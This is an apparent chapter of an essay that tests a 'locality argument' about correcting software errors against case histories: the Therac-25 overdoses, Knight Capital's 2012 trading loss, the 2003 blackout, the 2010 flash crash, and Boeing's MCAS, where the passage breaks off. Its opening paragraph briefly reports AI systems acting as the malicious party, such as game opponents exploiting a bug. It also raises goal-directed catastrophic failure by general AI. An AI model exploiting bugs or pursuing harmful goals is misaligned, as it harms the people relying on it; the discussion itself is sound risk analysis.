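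The remaining disagreement is about whether the AI failures to fear are the same kind of event as a software bug. Williams and Yampolskiy found malicious intent in only eight of 92 incidents they examined from a public database of AI failures. The AI itself could be seen as the malicious party in just two of those eight: a video game in which computer-controlled opponents exploited a bug to overpower the players, and a feud between programs that edited Wikipedia. The record up to 2021 therefore consisted almost entirely of accidents, with very little goal-directed failure. Yet Williams and Yampolskiy endorse the view that safety failures would be fundamentally different with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Somebody who shares this view could fully accept the locality argument and still expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

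## Therac-25 and Knight Capital

The direct damage from the Therac-25 accidents was limited to one product, and that from Knight Capital's trading error to one firm. The errors differed mainly in speed. The Therac-25 overdosed six patients over 19 months, while its manufacturer maintained that an overdose was impossible. Knight Capital's staff could see almost at once that something was wrong, but 45 minutes of unwanted trading cost the firm more than $460 million.

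### A machine with two beams

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that treats cancer with a beam of fast electrons. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company, installed five in the United States and six in Canada. There was never an official investigation of the accidents, but in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner reconstructed them from lawsuits and regulators' files.

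The Therac-25 treated patients in two ways. For shallow tumours, it aimed electrons directly at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target that turned them into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened the X-rays out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that this mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as the electron mode did. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable that moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In another turntable position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam itself was supposed to stay off.

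The main danger of such a machine is that the strong X-ray current could come on without the target and filter in place. Manufacturers traditionally prevented this with interlocks, which are switches and circuits that physically block the beam unless the turntable is in the right position. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had these interlocks, and its computer only made the machine more convenient to use. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of the interlocks with software checks, and so delegated much more to the software than before.

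One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from an older machine's code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had already reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion but did not justify the number.

### The two known faults

A race condition caused two of the overdoses. The operator typed "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, along with the rest of the prescription. One part of the program then prepared the beam, including some magnets that took about eight seconds to set. It checked for changes to the prescription only at the start of those eight seconds. If the operator corrected a wrong "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over, this part missed the change and kept the X-ray settings. Another part, running at the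 same time, picked up the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the software apparently had no check that the beam and the turntable matched. The patient then received the strong current in a narrow, unspread beam.

This Therac-25 fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The hospital in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, partly because its operator needed practice to type that fast.

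A different fault caused the last overdose. While the machine was setting up, the program ran through the same routine several hundred times, checking the turntable's position on each pass unless a certain variable was zero. The programmer made this variable go up by one on every pass, though any fixed number other than zero would have worked. The variable was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the full beam could come on with only the mirror in its path. AECL corrected the fault by giving the variable a fixed nonzero value.

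Nobody knows what caused the other three overdoses, though an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the rolling counter had probably also caused the one in Hamilton, Ontario.

The machine's error messages gave operators almost no help. During the Tyler accidents, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the side of the machine explained as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book on software safety, that AECL had expected to use such messages only during development. The machine treated the problem as only a "pause", and the operator could resume treatment with one key, up to five times in a row. Pauses were so common that a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose malfunctions on some days.

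Worse, an overdose looked like an underdose, because the radiation overwhelmed the instruments that measured it and they gave a low reading. In Tyler in March 1986, the console showed only 6 of the 202 prescribed units as delivered, so the operator resumed the treatment. The patient was already climbing off the table when the beam hit him again. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

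### The six patients

A normal treatment delivered about 200 rads (the rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation). A chest X-ray gives a fraction of one rad, according to *Fatal Dose*, an account of the accidents. A dose of 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill, but the Therac-25 overdoses hit small areas of the body, so not all of them were fatal. The figures below are estimates because the dose from the same fault varied enormously from machine to machine.

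| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | a woman of 61 lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | a woman of 40 died of her cancer in November; the overdose had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a new one |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | a woman survived with scars and a minor disability after surgery |
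| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | a man lost the use of both legs, his left arm and his voice, and died of complications five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | about 25,000 in AECL's later test of the fault | a man suffered brain damage and died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, 17 January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | a man with terminal cancer died in April of complications related to the overdose |

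Measured by deaths, the Therac-25 error was small. Three people died of the overdoses or their complications, and one of them was already dying.

### Why AECL denied the fault

The patient in Marietta told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. Her doctors first thought the burn was a symptom of her disease or a normal reaction to treatment, and they kept sending her back to the same machine. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, called AECL to ask whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it couldn't.

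After the Hamilton accident, AECL couldn't reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". They admitted to the FDA that they were not sure of the cause.

This repair also did harm, because AECL's claim about the improvement led hospital staff in Yakima to rule out an overdose when a patient developed a strange striped burn that December. They suspected her heating pad instead, and X-rayed it to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote to them that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury, and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". AECL already knew about the Hamilton accident, and Leveson and Turner conclude that some of its administrators must have known that the Marietta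 patient was suing. After the March accident in Tyler, according to the hospital's physicist, AECL's staff again said they knew of no overdoses. They suggested that the patient had suffered an electric shock.

Confusion inside AECL is part of the explanation. The company had no procedure for following up accident reports, and *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003), a case history for teaching engineering ethics, found no evidence that news of the Marietta lawsuit reached the engineers who dealt with later accidents. AECL's staff also trusted the software so much that they looked for faults in the hardware. But confusion doesn't fully explain why they failed to mention Hamilton, which the company had investigated itself. AECL also had an interest in the machine being safe. If that interest made its staff slower to look for the fault, the case counts against the premise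 that nothing selects honest errors for staying hidden. The evidence doesn't show how much self-interest contributed to the delay.

Hospitals had little chance of learning about Therac-25 accidents elsewhere, so each thought its own was the only one. American law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals had no such duty until 1990. Congress's auditors found that the FDA heard of less than 1 percent of the deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals.

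In November 1985, Canadian officials told AECL to make the Therac-25 end the treatment after a dose malfunction, so that nobody could resume it with one key. AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could resume treatment, from five to three. The change officials requested might have spared the March patient in Tyler his second dose.

### How the machine left service

Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, brought the denials to an end. After the April accident, he took the machine out of service and asked the operator to repeat exactly what she had typed. They eventually produced Malfunction 54 and realised that it depended on how fast she typed. When an AECL engineer said he couldn't reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured the dose on its own machine and got 25,000 rads, ten months after the first overdose.

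Even then, the Therac-25 stayed in use. AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts so that nobody could edit a prescription. The letter didn't explain the danger, so the FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and made AECL send another. AECL and the FDA were still negotiating over repairs when the rolling counter caused the second Yakima overdose. AECL's quality assurance manager acknowledged that making the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it.

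In February 1987, 20 months after the Marietta accident, the FDA and the Canadian government had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. According to *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25*, the FDA had no power to order a recall and could only recommend one. AECL got approval that summer for a fifth version of its repair plan. The plan added hardware that would cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985. The refitted machines went back into service, and there were no further reports of accidents.

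The older Therac-20 contained the same race condition. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to the fault that had killed people on the Therac-25. Independent circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance there. This contrast strongly supports the view that past damage depended on the system around an error as well as on the error itself.

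The Therac-25 itself was corrected, but the industry as a whole seems to have learned much less from the case. Thirty years later, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, called the overdoses "the first of many" because similar accidents in radiation therapy had continued. Engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software. She also points out that nearly all accidents involving software come from mistakes in specifying what the software should do. Coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are the exception, so hunting for bugs would prevent few of the other accidents.

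### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, settled its case against the firm.

The error began in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter of the shares it had traded to stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight's programmers moved that counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

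In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would start on 1 August. Knight's developers wrote new code for the router and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. The flag used to switch on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code, which was safe only if the new code replaced Power Peg on every server. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

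Knight had a warning on the morning of 1 August. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the missing code. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order had been filled and kept sending more in a loop. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the server could buy them and then go on buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

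Senior staff soon saw huge positions building up in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. The limit had no effect, because Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring program didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from. Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the technology team tried to find the problem while the router kept trading.

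One of their attempted fixes, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, made the problem much worse. Undoing a recent update is often sensible when something breaks, but here it left all eight servers with the old Power Peg code, which the flag now activated.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's attempt to fill 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to obtain. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $2.2 million for each customer order.

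The episode also affected other traders, some of whom got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the episode. The episode left Knight with less capital than brokers must hold. Outside investors rescued it with emergency funding, and in July 2013 it lost its independence when it merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

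### The market access rule

Regulators had already tried to prevent this kind of failure. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule covers brokers with direct access to exchanges and requires them to have:

- controls that block erroneous orders, including duplicates, before they reach the market
- controls that block orders once a customer or the firm exceeds a financial limit set in advance
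- a written description of these controls, and a review of them at least once a year
- an annual certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply with the rule.

Working versions of the first two controls would probably have made the loss far smaller. The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with those going in, which would have exposed the error quickly. Knight had controls earlier in its systems, but they couldn't catch an error that began in the router. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The review had not considered what would happen if the router went wrong. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because a drafting error made it state that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice.

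Knight could also have learned from a smaller accident in October 2011. One trading desk was still using data from a weekend test of the firm's disaster plans when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. AECL had made a similar mistake when it redesigned a switch after the Hamilton accident. In both cases, the fix made the suspected error less likely but didn't prevent a different one.

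The SEC (2013) announced the settlement as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to have an independent consultant review its controls. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the error had cost Knight, so other firms must have learned much more from the loss than from the penalty.

### A slow error and a fast one

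The Therac-25 accidents continued even though the injuries were terrible and weeks or months passed between victims, which should have been nearly ideal conditions for visible damage to bring correction. The people who saw the injuries didn't know about the other accidents, and the people who knew about several of them didn't believe the machine was at fault. At Knight, the people who could stop the error saw it almost immediately, and they had every reason to act because the firm was losing its own money. But they didn't understand enough of what was happening to stop it in time.

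The Knight case is a problem for the idea that market forces will keep automated systems safe. Weak incentives might explain AECL's slowness, since patients bore most of the harm from its error, but Knight's incentives were about as strong as a firm's can be. Strong incentives may make a firm more careful before the next error, but they don't help much during one that lasts 45 minutes.

The Therac-25 also had few victims partly because there were few machines. Eleven machines caused six known overdoses before regulators withdrew them. At the same rate, 1,100 machines would have caused 600 overdoses and about 300 deaths. These figures are probably too high, because with so many accidents somebody like Hager might have found the fault within weeks. But that would have required the fault to become obvious faster than the machine spread, and AECL's record gives little reason to count on that.

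## The 2003 blackout and the 2010 flash crash

Power grids and stock markets, unlike a radiation machine or a single trading firm, connect thousands of organisations, so an error at one company can reach people who have never dealt with it. The blackout of 14 August 2003 started at one company in Ohio, and one fund manager's selling program helped set off the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

### An alarm that failed silently

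FirstEnergy's control room operators ran the power lines of northern Ohio using an energy management system, which collected measurements from power stations and substations and raised an alarm when something needed attention. Nobody could have followed all the measurements without it.

The last valid alarm came at 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The alarm program then got stuck on one event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, so the operators could still have learned what was happening by checking their screens one by one. But FirstEnergy had nothing to warn them that the alarms had failed, and a lack of alarms was also what they would see if the grid were healthy, so they had no reason to check.

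At 14:41, the server that ran the alarm program failed. The system automatically moved the program, still stuck, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The backup would have helped if the first server had broken down, but it couldn't protect against a fault in the program itself. FirstEnergy's IT staff received automatic pages, restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that every process was running. They didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and learned of the problem only at 15:42, when an operator told them.

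GE Energy, which made the system, needed about eight weeks to find the fault, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. It was a race condition, like one of the Therac-25's faults. Two processes could write to the same data at the same time, but only within a window of milliseconds, and GE's engineers had to slow the program down to reproduce the failure. The Blaster worm played no part in the blackout, though some people suspected sabotage because it had begun spreading across the internet three days earlier.

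A GE manager told The Register that the system had run for more than three million hours without this fault appearing. By the rule of thumb for trials without failures, this means only that the failure rate was probably below one per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the system, and if each ran one copy around the clock, together they would have accumulated about 876,000 hours a year. The record was therefore compatible with almost one such failure a year worldwide.

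### Three lines and the trees beneath them

The afternoon was warm but ordinary. A large generating unit near Cleveland had shut down at 13:31, which made the area more dependent on power from elsewhere, but the shutdown alone would not have caused a blackout.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 15:05 | the Harding–Chamberlin line disconnects, carrying 44 percent of its rated load |
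| 15:32 | the Hanna–Juniper line disconnects, at 88 percent |
| 15:41 | the Star–South Canton line disconnects, at 93 percent of its emergency rating |
| 15:42 | an operator tells the IT staff about the alarms |
| 16:05:57 | the Sammis–Star line disconnects and the failure begins to spread beyond northeastern Ohio |
| 16:10:45 | the northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |

Power lines sag as they heat up, and engineers allow for this when they build them. The three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 were all within their limits. They failed because each touched a tree that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. NERC, the industry's reliability council, calls these common-mode failures in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (July 2004) and says all three lines were extremely unlikely to fail so close together by chance. Each loss also pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

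FirstEnergy's operators didn't see any of this, although other people tried to tell them. American Electric Power, the company to the south, called at 14:32 because a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Staff at a nuclear plant called about what looked like line failures nearby, and regional coordinators called about possible overloads. The operators relied on their outdated information and discounted what the callers told them, which was correct.

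A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to catch problems that a single company missed. One of its programs estimated the state of the grid every five minutes, and another used that estimate to test what would happen if a line or power station failed. Shortly after noon the estimate went wrong because the program lacked data showing that a line in Indiana was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix the problem, forgot to switch them on again and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but the program failed again because it wrongly treated another line as working, and a MISO operator mistakenly confirmed that it was. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

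American Electric Power recognised that the Star–South Canton line was overloaded. At 15:35 it asked PJM, the coordinator for its region, to arrange a reduction in the electricity that companies were trading across the area. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes, but the line failed six minutes later. The Task Force later calculated that the reduction would hardly have helped anyway. By then, the only effective remedy was to cut off power to many customers around Cleveland. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this but didn't know it was necessary.

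### How disconnecting lines spread the blackout and ended it

A protective relay measures the voltage and current on a power line and disconnects it if the readings indicate a short circuit. This protects the equipment, but the power the line was carrying immediately flows onto other lines. If those are already near capacity, their relays may disconnect them too.

A relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line even though the line had no short circuit. The line was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that the relay, which was set to provide backup protection against distant faults, measured the same thing it would have during a short circuit further away. The failure then spread through Ohio and into Michigan, where similar relays disconnected more lines. Power that had flowed through Ohio surged around Lake Erie instead, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario towards Detroit. Within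 minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down. NERC judged that once Sammis–Star failed, the equipment then installed had little if any chance of stopping the cascade.

Relays also helped stop the blackout from spreading. By disconnecting lines, they divided the grid into "islands", areas with no working connection to the rest. An island has to balance its own supply and demand within seconds. If it has too little generation, automatic equipment cuts off some customers, and if that is not enough, its power stations shut down to avoid damage. Much of New York went dark this way. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces were better balanced and kept their power after separating from New York.

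The disturbance barely affected Quebec, because nearly all its links to its neighbours convert the power to direct current and back, and disturbances don't easily pass through such links. The Task Force notes that these links also can't supply instant help when a power station fails. Grid engineers had joined their networks so that neighbours could help one another through small failures, but the same connections let a large failure spread, which is the kind of tight coupling that worried Perrow.

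The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Parts of the United States had no electricity for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, roughly 9 to 22 times what Knight Capital lost. Canada's economic output fell 0.7 percent that August. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that New York City had about 90 more deaths during the blackout than expected. Most were from disease, which may explain why people didn't attribute them to the blackout at the time. The estimate covers only one city, so the full toll was probably higher, but it would have to be more than ten times that estimate to rise above the "serious" level on the scale of harm.

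### How much of the blackout was a software error

NERC blamed the blackout on decisions by people and organisations, not on "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor. FirstEnergy had no way to detect an alarm failure, no procedure for telling operators about one, and no other display that gave them a quick view of the whole grid. It had also let trees grow too close to its power lines. MISO was monitoring the grid with outdated information.

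This is more a view about who should have prevented the blackout than a denial that the software mattered, since only the company could be held responsible. NERC's own account relies on the alarm failure at almost every step, since working alarms would have alerted the operators to the first lost line at 15:05, an hour before the cascade. The Task Force's simulations suggested that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron during that hour, 2.4 percent of what was eventually lost, could have prevented the cascade.

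It's less certain that the operators would have done so. They rarely cut off customers on purpose, FirstEnergy had not trained them well for emergencies, and the company didn't routinely calculate whether its grid could survive another failure. Still, they would have had several less drastic options in the first half hour and a reason to believe the people calling them.

NERC counted each cause of the blackout as necessary, so no percentage of the damage can be assigned to the software. If either pruning the trees or a working alarm would have prevented the whole blackout, all of the damage can be attributed to each failure, and the shares add up to far more than 100 percent. To measure how much harm a software fault can contribute to, it makes sense to count the full $4 billion to $10 billion and every death. But an estimate of how often such a fault does so much harm should take into account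 that the blackout also required neglected trees, an analyst's lapse and a grid already short of local generation. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before in other ways without causing a blackout.

The software was also the part that people corrected best. Within months, GE sent a patch to every customer, including those who no longer paid for support. NERC found that organisational faults such as poor tree-trimming, weak operator training and inadequate displays had featured in earlier large blackouts, and that nobody had systematically checked whether companies acted on the lessons. This supports the locality argument's claim about repair for the bug, but not for the conditions that let the bug do so much damage.

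### A program that sold without looking at the price

The flash crash involved no known bug in the program that began the heavy selling. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, reconstructs what happened. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Mother Jones (2010) named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas.

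The seller's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Tying sales to volume makes sense on a normal day, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. A person who saw prices collapsing would probably have slowed down, but the program had no instruction to do so.

High-frequency traders bought many of the selling program's contracts. These firms use programs to buy and sell in fractions of a second, and they try not to hold much for long. Their programs soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. Suppose it sells 100 contracts, and fast traders then pass each one on ten times. That makes 1,100 trades, and 9 percent of 1,100 is 99, so the program sells 99 more contracts in the next minute, even if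 nobody else trades.

The real figures suggest a similar process. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy E-Minis had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The selling program finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same investor had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts with a method that took price and time into account.

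Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from Chicago futures to New York shares by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. In the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton says the disruption was widespread "within minutes". The Dow Jones index, which follows 30 large American companies, was down about 9 percent for the day at its lowest point, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010).

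### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28, just as the E-Mini reached its lowest price of the day, the futures exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trades for five seconds. The exchange pauses trading automatically when the next trades would trigger a chain of further sales. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match them (IFM, 2011).

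Prices began to recover as soon as trading resumed. In June 2010, the head of the exchange's parent company told an advisory committee that the pause was part of the reason, according to CFTC and SEC minutes. The timing supports his claim, although he had an interest in praising his own safeguard. The selling program's trades support it too. The program ran until about 2:51, selling roughly 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so while prices were rising, so the market could absorb the sales once buyers had a moment to return.

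Individual shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved strangely, so that staff could check the data. This precaution made sense for each firm, but when many of them stopped at once, the market lost buyers it badly needed. Some of the remaining offers were never meant for real trades. Firms required to quote a price at all times could comply by quoting an absurd one, such as a cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent.

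By 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. These trades had been made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those just before the plunge.

### Fast traders and a man in west London

Waddell & Reed said its trades were only 1 percent of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. That figure is about right, since 5.7 million contracts changed hands that day. But the firm made its sales in 20 minutes, so a whole day's trading is a poor comparison.

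The role of the high-frequency traders is harder to judge. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. The 2011 version concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The 2014 version says they contributed by demanding "immediacy", which means trading at once at the best available price and leaving slower traders with worse ones. The abstract of the final version instead stresses that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell. If that is correct, these programs need not have malfunctioned. The same behaviour that did little harm on a calm day contributed to a crash when one very large seller arrived.

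In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. In a practice called spoofing, he had used a program to place large E-Mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to a year's home detention. His plea did not settle how much his orders contributed to the crash on 6 May.

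The authorities argued that Sarao's orders made up a large part of the visible offers to sell that day and so helped weaken prices. The regulators' 2010 findings had explained the crash without mentioning spoofing. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied detailed market data and found it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They blamed market conditions and the way the large investor sold. Sarao had switched his program off a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash. He may have made the market somewhat more fragile, but the evidence that the large investor's selling program contributed is much stronger.

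The crash still counts mostly as an honest error, even if Sarao made it slightly worse. Waddell & Reed wanted to reduce its risk and had no reason to want prices to collapse while it was selling.

### Limits on the price of a single share

In 2010, American markets had rules for stopping all trading after a very large fall in the Dow, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. The exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in a single share. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, told the advisory committee that within two weeks of the crash the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 percent in five minutes. The pauses began in June. The committee later recommended extending them to all but the least-traded shares and funds, according to WatersTechnology's *13 Steps to Avoid the Next Flash Crash*. The SEC also banned the absurdly priced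 quotes.

A pause of this kind starts only after somebody has traded at a bad price. Starting in 2013, exchanges replaced the pauses with a system called "limit up-limit down", which prevents such trades. It blocks any trade outside a band around the share's average price over the past five minutes. For large companies, the band is usually 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

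On 24 August 2015, frightened investors sent the market sharply lower at the open, and the new limits triggered almost 1,300 trading pauses that day. Many were in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, and several funds fell much further than their holdings. The limits prevented trades at a cent, but pauses in one security made it harder to price others.

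Price limits also address only one kind of error. They do little to stop a firm from buying far too many shares at ordinary prices, which was much of Knight Capital's problem in 2012.

### What crossed the borders between companies

In Ohio, electricity flowed instantly between power companies' networks, but the companies and grid coordinators shared information slowly or not at all. American Electric Power knew about one failed line, and MISO received data about others, but its staff didn't recognise them as failures. By 15:48, PJM could see that the Sammis–Star line might overload, but NERC found that PJM had no effective procedure for resolving such a problem with MISO. Together, these organisations had enough information to see the danger well before 16:05. FirstEnergy also had too little incentive to prevent the damage, because most of the people who lost power were not its customers.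 Reliability standards were effectively voluntary in 2003, and Congress made them enforceable two years later.

In the flash crash, information moved between organisations very quickly because traders could make money by moving it. An arbitrageur who sees a low price in Chicago can profit by selling in New York, which is usually useful because it keeps the two markets in line. On 6 May, this trading also spread mistaken prices from one market to the others. This counts against the locality argument's premise that nothing selects an honest error's effects for spreading. The crash could spread without anyone wanting it, as long as individual traders gained from each step. But the profit motive also helped to end the crash, since shares at half their normal price are a bargain.

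A power grid cannot recover that quickly. A price can recover as soon as buyers return, but most power stations need electricity from outside to start. After the blackout, engineers had to begin with the few areas and stations still running and gradually reconnect the rest, keeping supply matched to demand throughout. Hospitals, water pumps and air conditioners went without power in the meantime, and people died before it was restored.

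Even the flash crash was only partly reversible. Cancelling a trade helps the seller but takes a bargain away from the buyer, so the authorities had to decide how far a price must have moved before they would cancel a trade, and they chose 60 percent. An investor whose standing order sold shares at half their earlier price could not get the trade cancelled, although the shares were back near their earlier price within minutes.

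## Why the Boeing 737 MAX failures ended after two crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and regulators then grounded the type for about 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Correcting the fault could protect only later passengers, whereas share prices recovered within minutes of the flash crash. Whether the grounding counts as successful correction depends largely on what people did in the 132 days between the two crashes.

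### What MCAS was for

The MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Boeing gave it larger engines, and early tests showed that these would change how it handled with its nose high. The pilot's controls might become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Certification rules forbid controls that lighten in this way. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training. It therefore added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The fullest technical account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

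MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser with a thumb switch so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS moved it without the pilots' input when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were retracted and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was too high.

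The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight-control computers. Boeing built MCAS as an extension of an older trim function, which ran on one computer at a time. Each computer read only the sensor on its own side, so one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

A pilot could stop MCAS with the thumb switch, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot took back only 1.5, the aircraft would be one degree further out of trim after each round, and from a typical setting after take-off, the stabiliser would reach its limit in about six rounds. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column cut off any nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work even when the pilot was pulling up.

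### A fault in the requirements

At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

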